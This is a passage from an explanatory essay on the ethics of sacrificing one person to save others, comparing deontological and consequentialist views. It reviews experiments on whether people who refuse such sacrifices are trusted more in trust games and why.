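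Deontologists object instead that the model scores procedures only by lives saved and lost. It counts a person the agent kills and a person she fails to save as equal losses, contrary to Foot's ranking of duties. When 2 percent of apparent emergencies are real, deciding case by case saves a net 270 lives, but the agent kills 490 people without saving anyone and another 190 to save others. A deontologist can accept every number in the table and still hold that all 680 killings are wrong. At 1 percent, the deontologist will agree with the consequentialist that the agent should never sacrifice anyone, but will deny that the reason is the 115 lives this saves.

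Consequentialists can also disagree about the killings. If actual results determine what is right, the 95 killings that saved five people each were right, even when the agent would do better never to sacrifice anyone. If expected results determine it, and the agent should have known how unreliable she was, those 95 killings were as wrong as the 495 pointless ones. Vallentyne thinks the facts at the time of the choice determine whether an act is permissible, while the agent's evidence determines whether she is to blame. On his view, a consequentialist could say a surgeon was permitted to kill because the killing was going to save five people, and still blame the surgeon for a decision that would usually have killed someone for nothing.

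## Whether people who refuse to sacrifice are trusted more

The model of mistaken sacrifices leaves out how other people react when they learn how an agent decides. If they trust her more because she refuses to kill, she has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how often she would be wrong.

### The partner-choice hypothesis

Some psychologists use trust to explain why so many people condemn pushing the heavy man. People benefit when others choose them as friends, spouses or business partners, and others choose those who seem likely to cooperate. If condemning certain harms outright makes someone look reliable, people inclined to do so would have gained more from cooperation, and the inclination could have spread by evolution.

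Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, give two reasons why people might prefer a partner who condemns sacrificing one person to save others. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. Refusing to push a person to their death also suggests an aversion to hurting people.

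If this hypothesis is right, people would tend to condemn pushing whether or not it is wrong, so their condemnation is weaker evidence that it is wrong. A deontologist could reply that people want partners who respect others because respect matters morally.

### The trust games

In a trust game, an investor receives a small sum and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies this amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to return. If the investor sends ten cents and it becomes thirty, the investor gains only if the partner returns more than ten. The amount sent therefore measures how much the investor trusts the partner.

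Everett and colleagues gave American participants up to 30 cents to invest in a partner. Participants first read their partner's view of a dilemma and a short reason for it, such as that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. The table compares how much they sent to partners who rejected the sacrifice (refusers) and partners who endorsed it (sacrificers).

| Case | Participants | Share sent to refusers | Share sent to sacrificers |
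|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Footbridge with a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

When participants played for real money, they gave nearly 50 percent more to people who had refused to push in Footbridge than to people who had chosen to push, and 74 percent said they would rather play with someone who had refused. Participants who approved of pushing showed no clear preference, though there were only about 40 of them. In another experiment, participants saw people who chose to sacrifice as more moral if they said the decision had been very difficult rather than easy, but the difficulty had no significant effect on how much money they received.

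The preference for refusers was smaller when a trapdoor replaced the push, and in Switch the difference in the table is not statistically significant. A larger experiment with 740 people also found no significant difference in the money sent in Switch, but 64 percent wanted a partner who would turn the trolley. Everett and colleagues conclude that people distrust those who are willing to use someone as a means.

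In the last case, a soldier caught in a trap begs his leader not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants sent more money to people who would kill him, although they rated those who refused as more moral. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier explicitly asked either to die or to live, and participants sent more to partners whose answer matched his wishes. These results fit a procedure based on consent and respect better than an absolute rule against killing.

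Bostyn and Roets (2017) repeated the research in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*. FORRT's database entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists their replication as successful and quotes their conclusion that people trust deontologists more in such games.

People in China also place less trust in those who approve of the push. In *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2025) had 159 people invest up to ten tokens in a partner, first knowing nothing about the partner and then after reading the partner's answer to Footbridge. Average investments rose from 5.8 to 6.9 tokens for partners who refused to sacrifice and fell from 5.9 to 3.7 for those who approved. About two-thirds of the final gap came from distrust of those who approved, and the rest from extra trust in those who refused. In a second experiment,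 with 346 people, the penalty was larger for endorsing a push than for endorsing the use of a trapdoor.

### Harming strangers and helping them

Consequentialists may also lose trust by being impartial, since a friend who counts everyone's welfare equally might help a stranger instead of you. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied impartiality separately from instrumental harm in four experiments with 2,086 people. In one impartiality dilemma, a grandmother can spend $500 on repairing her grandson's car or on polio vaccinations in poor countries. The harm dilemmas included Footbridge and one in which a researcher can identify a life-saving vaccine through a deadly test on her assistants.

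Participants rated how good the person giving each answer would be in four roles. All four experiments included dilemmas about impartiality, and three also included dilemmas about harm.

| Role | People who refused to harm | People who put family before strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Preferred in all three | Preferred in all four |
| Spouse | Preferred in all three | Preferred in all four |
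| Boss | Preferred in two, no difference in one | Preferred in one, no difference in three |
| Political leader | Preferred in two, no difference in one | Rated worse in two, no difference in two |

The results are consistent for friends and spouses but not for bosses and leaders. In the fourth experiment, participants thought people who favoured the charity were more altruistic than people who favoured the grandson, but would make worse friends. The researchers suggest that effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good, may get the same reaction.

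Impartiality made no significant difference to how much money participants sent in a trust game. Participants sent more to people who refused to harm, 20.1 cents out of 30 compared with 17.2 for those who did not refuse. But this difference came from the vaccine story, and the experiment did not reproduce the earlier result for Footbridge. The researchers suspect that regular survey-takers had seen Footbridge too often. They may be right, but the failure to reproduce the result makes the size of the original effect less certain.

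### Predictability

Refusers may seem trustworthy mainly because they seem predictable. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners*, found that people see sacrificers as both less predictable and less moral. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes the six studies in the published version, which involved 1,988 Americans and 81 Dani people in Papua. The Dani participants were unfamiliar with railways, so they judged a version with a falling tree. When the researchers made sacrificers seem more predictable, participants no longer thought refusers were more moral. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021), participants did not prefer refusers simply because refusers were similar to them or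 behaved typically.

Anyone who knows how many people are on each track can predict what an act-consequentialist will do, but a sacrificer's friends usually don't know what she will think is at stake when she decides whether to keep a promise to them. If she never broke promises, they could predict that she would keep this one without knowing anything about her other options. Turpin suggests that people worry about some unknown offer that would lead the sacrificer to betray them.

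Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) asks whether this is good news for rule-consequentialists. It could be, since someone who keeps promises because the practice does the most good may be as predictable as a deontologist. But predictability is not enough for trust, since people can predict that a habitual thief will steal and still not trust him. Turpin's studies covered only decisions about killing, so they do not show how much predictability matters in other decisions.

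### When people trust sacrificers more

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. They wrote 32 versions of a story in which gas is leaking into a hospital room with several patients, and a ventilation system can move it into a room with one soldier. The versions differed in whether the gas was deadly, whether it threatened three patients or ten, whether the sacrifice required an action, whether it made use of the soldier, and whether the person deciding had caused the leak. Each of 930 participants played trust games with four people who refused to sacrifice the soldier and four who chose to.

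Participants trusted people more when they agreed with them about the sacrifice. Those who endorsed it entrusted about 2.7 more of their ten credits to sacrificers than to refusers, while those who rejected it entrusted about 1.5 more to refusers. Most participants endorsed the sacrifice, so sacrificers received more credits overall. The details of the story mattered much less. Participants trusted sacrificers somewhat more when the gas was deadly or threatened ten patients, but whether the sacrifice made use of the soldier had no detectable effect.

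The researchers had excluded 470 other people, mostly for failing a question that they later decided might have been confusing. Including them did not change the main result. In a pilot study with 272 people, participants favoured refusers in Footbridge but favoured sacrificers in a case about flooding a small town to save a larger one. In both cases, participants' own answers affected whom they trusted.

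Bostyn and colleagues suggest that agreement could also explain the result for the soldier in the trap, where most participants approved of killing him. Agreement probably doesn't explain all of the Footbridge result. In the real-money experiment of 2016, 28 percent of participants approved of pushing. If agreement had mattered as much as it did in the gas story, refusers would have received only about 0.3 more credits out of ten, but the actual difference was equivalent to 1.9. This estimate is rough, because agreement may matter more in some dilemmas than in others. Still, refusers seem to have a further advantage in Footbridge that they lack in the gas story.

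### Whether refusers deserve more trust

Everett and colleagues' 2016 experiments measured only whom people trust. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, also measured how the trusted partners behaved. Investors could send a partner 20 cents, which the experimenters tripled. About 69 percent sent the money to a partner who had refused to sacrifice, and 58 percent to one who had chosen to. Refusers returned 33.2 percent of the tripled sum (19.9 cents) and sacrificers 34.4 percent (20.6 cents), so investors roughly broke even on average with either.

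Only 72 people in this experiment decided how much to return, so it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The reported figures for trust are inconsistent, since the averages differ by 11 or 12 points but the statistical analysis gives a gap of 21. A second experiment found a similar pattern for generosity. Participants guessed that refusers would give a stranger 30 percent of a small sum and that sacrificers would give 24 percent, but refusers actually gave 22 percent and sacrificers 24 percent.

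The 2018 experiments by Everett and colleagues included a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. Participants who gave consequentialist answers cooperated 77 percent of the time, and those who refused to sacrifice cooperated 64 percent of the time. The difference was not significant in the main analysis, and the result does not support the idea that refusers are more cooperative. Refusers cooperated less partly because they were less willing to cooperate with consequentialists.

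All these games involve small sums and strangers who will never meet again. Everett and colleagues point out that refusers might still be more loyal to their friends. Capraro and colleagues also cite a study in which refusers contributed more in an imaginary four-player game, though they were no more trustworthy in a trust game. There is little evidence so far that someone's answer to a trolley problem shows whether they deserve trust.

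Deciding without calculating is not always a sign of trustworthiness. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, people who refused to help someone without checking what it would cost them later returned 16 percent in a trust game, while those who checked the cost before refusing returned 21 percent.

### Trust as a reason for following a rule

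A consequentialist should care about trust even when people give it for bad reasons, because trust has consequences. In Xu's first experiment, participants invested 3.2 more tokens in refusers than in sacrificers. Tripling this extra investment created 6.3 new tokens, however the partner divided the total. The effects in a hospital could be much larger. In the earlier model, when 2 percent of apparent emergencies were real, deciding case by case saved a net 270 lives. If the surgeons' willingness to kill frightened patients away and more than 270 died as a result, a rule against killing would save more lives.

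This is a consequentialist argument for a deontological procedure, so it cannot show that killing is wrong apart from its effects. The argument also depends on what people happen to distrust. The evidence gives a bystander in Switch little reason to leave the trolley alone, and in a community where most people favoured sacrifice, it might give her a reason to turn the trolley. A deontologist who thinks using people is wrong would still think so if her neighbours came to approve of it.

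People can also earn trust by refusing even if they don't follow a rule against killing. In the follow-up about the trapped soldier, participants trusted partners who respected his wishes to the same degree, whatever reason the partners gave. An act-consequentialist could therefore earn trust by giving the popular answer and keeping her reasons to herself. People seem to adjust their answers to an audience. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets gave participants made-up figures about what most others had chosen. Participants conformed strongly to a majority that refused the sacrifice but hardly at all to one that endorsed it. The researchers attribute this difference to a reluctance to appear consequentialist.

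A reputation for refusing to sacrifice people is harder to keep outside an experiment. Everett and colleagues suggest that a strict moral code makes hypocrisy easier to expose, because it leaves less room for excuses. A surgeon who publicly promises never to kill a patient, but privately allows exceptions, has to hide every exception from nurses, relatives and investigators. If one case comes to light, patients may stop trusting other surgeons too. A consequentialist who takes this risk seriously may decide that the safest way to seem unwilling to kill patients is to become unwilling, as two-level consequentialists recommend.
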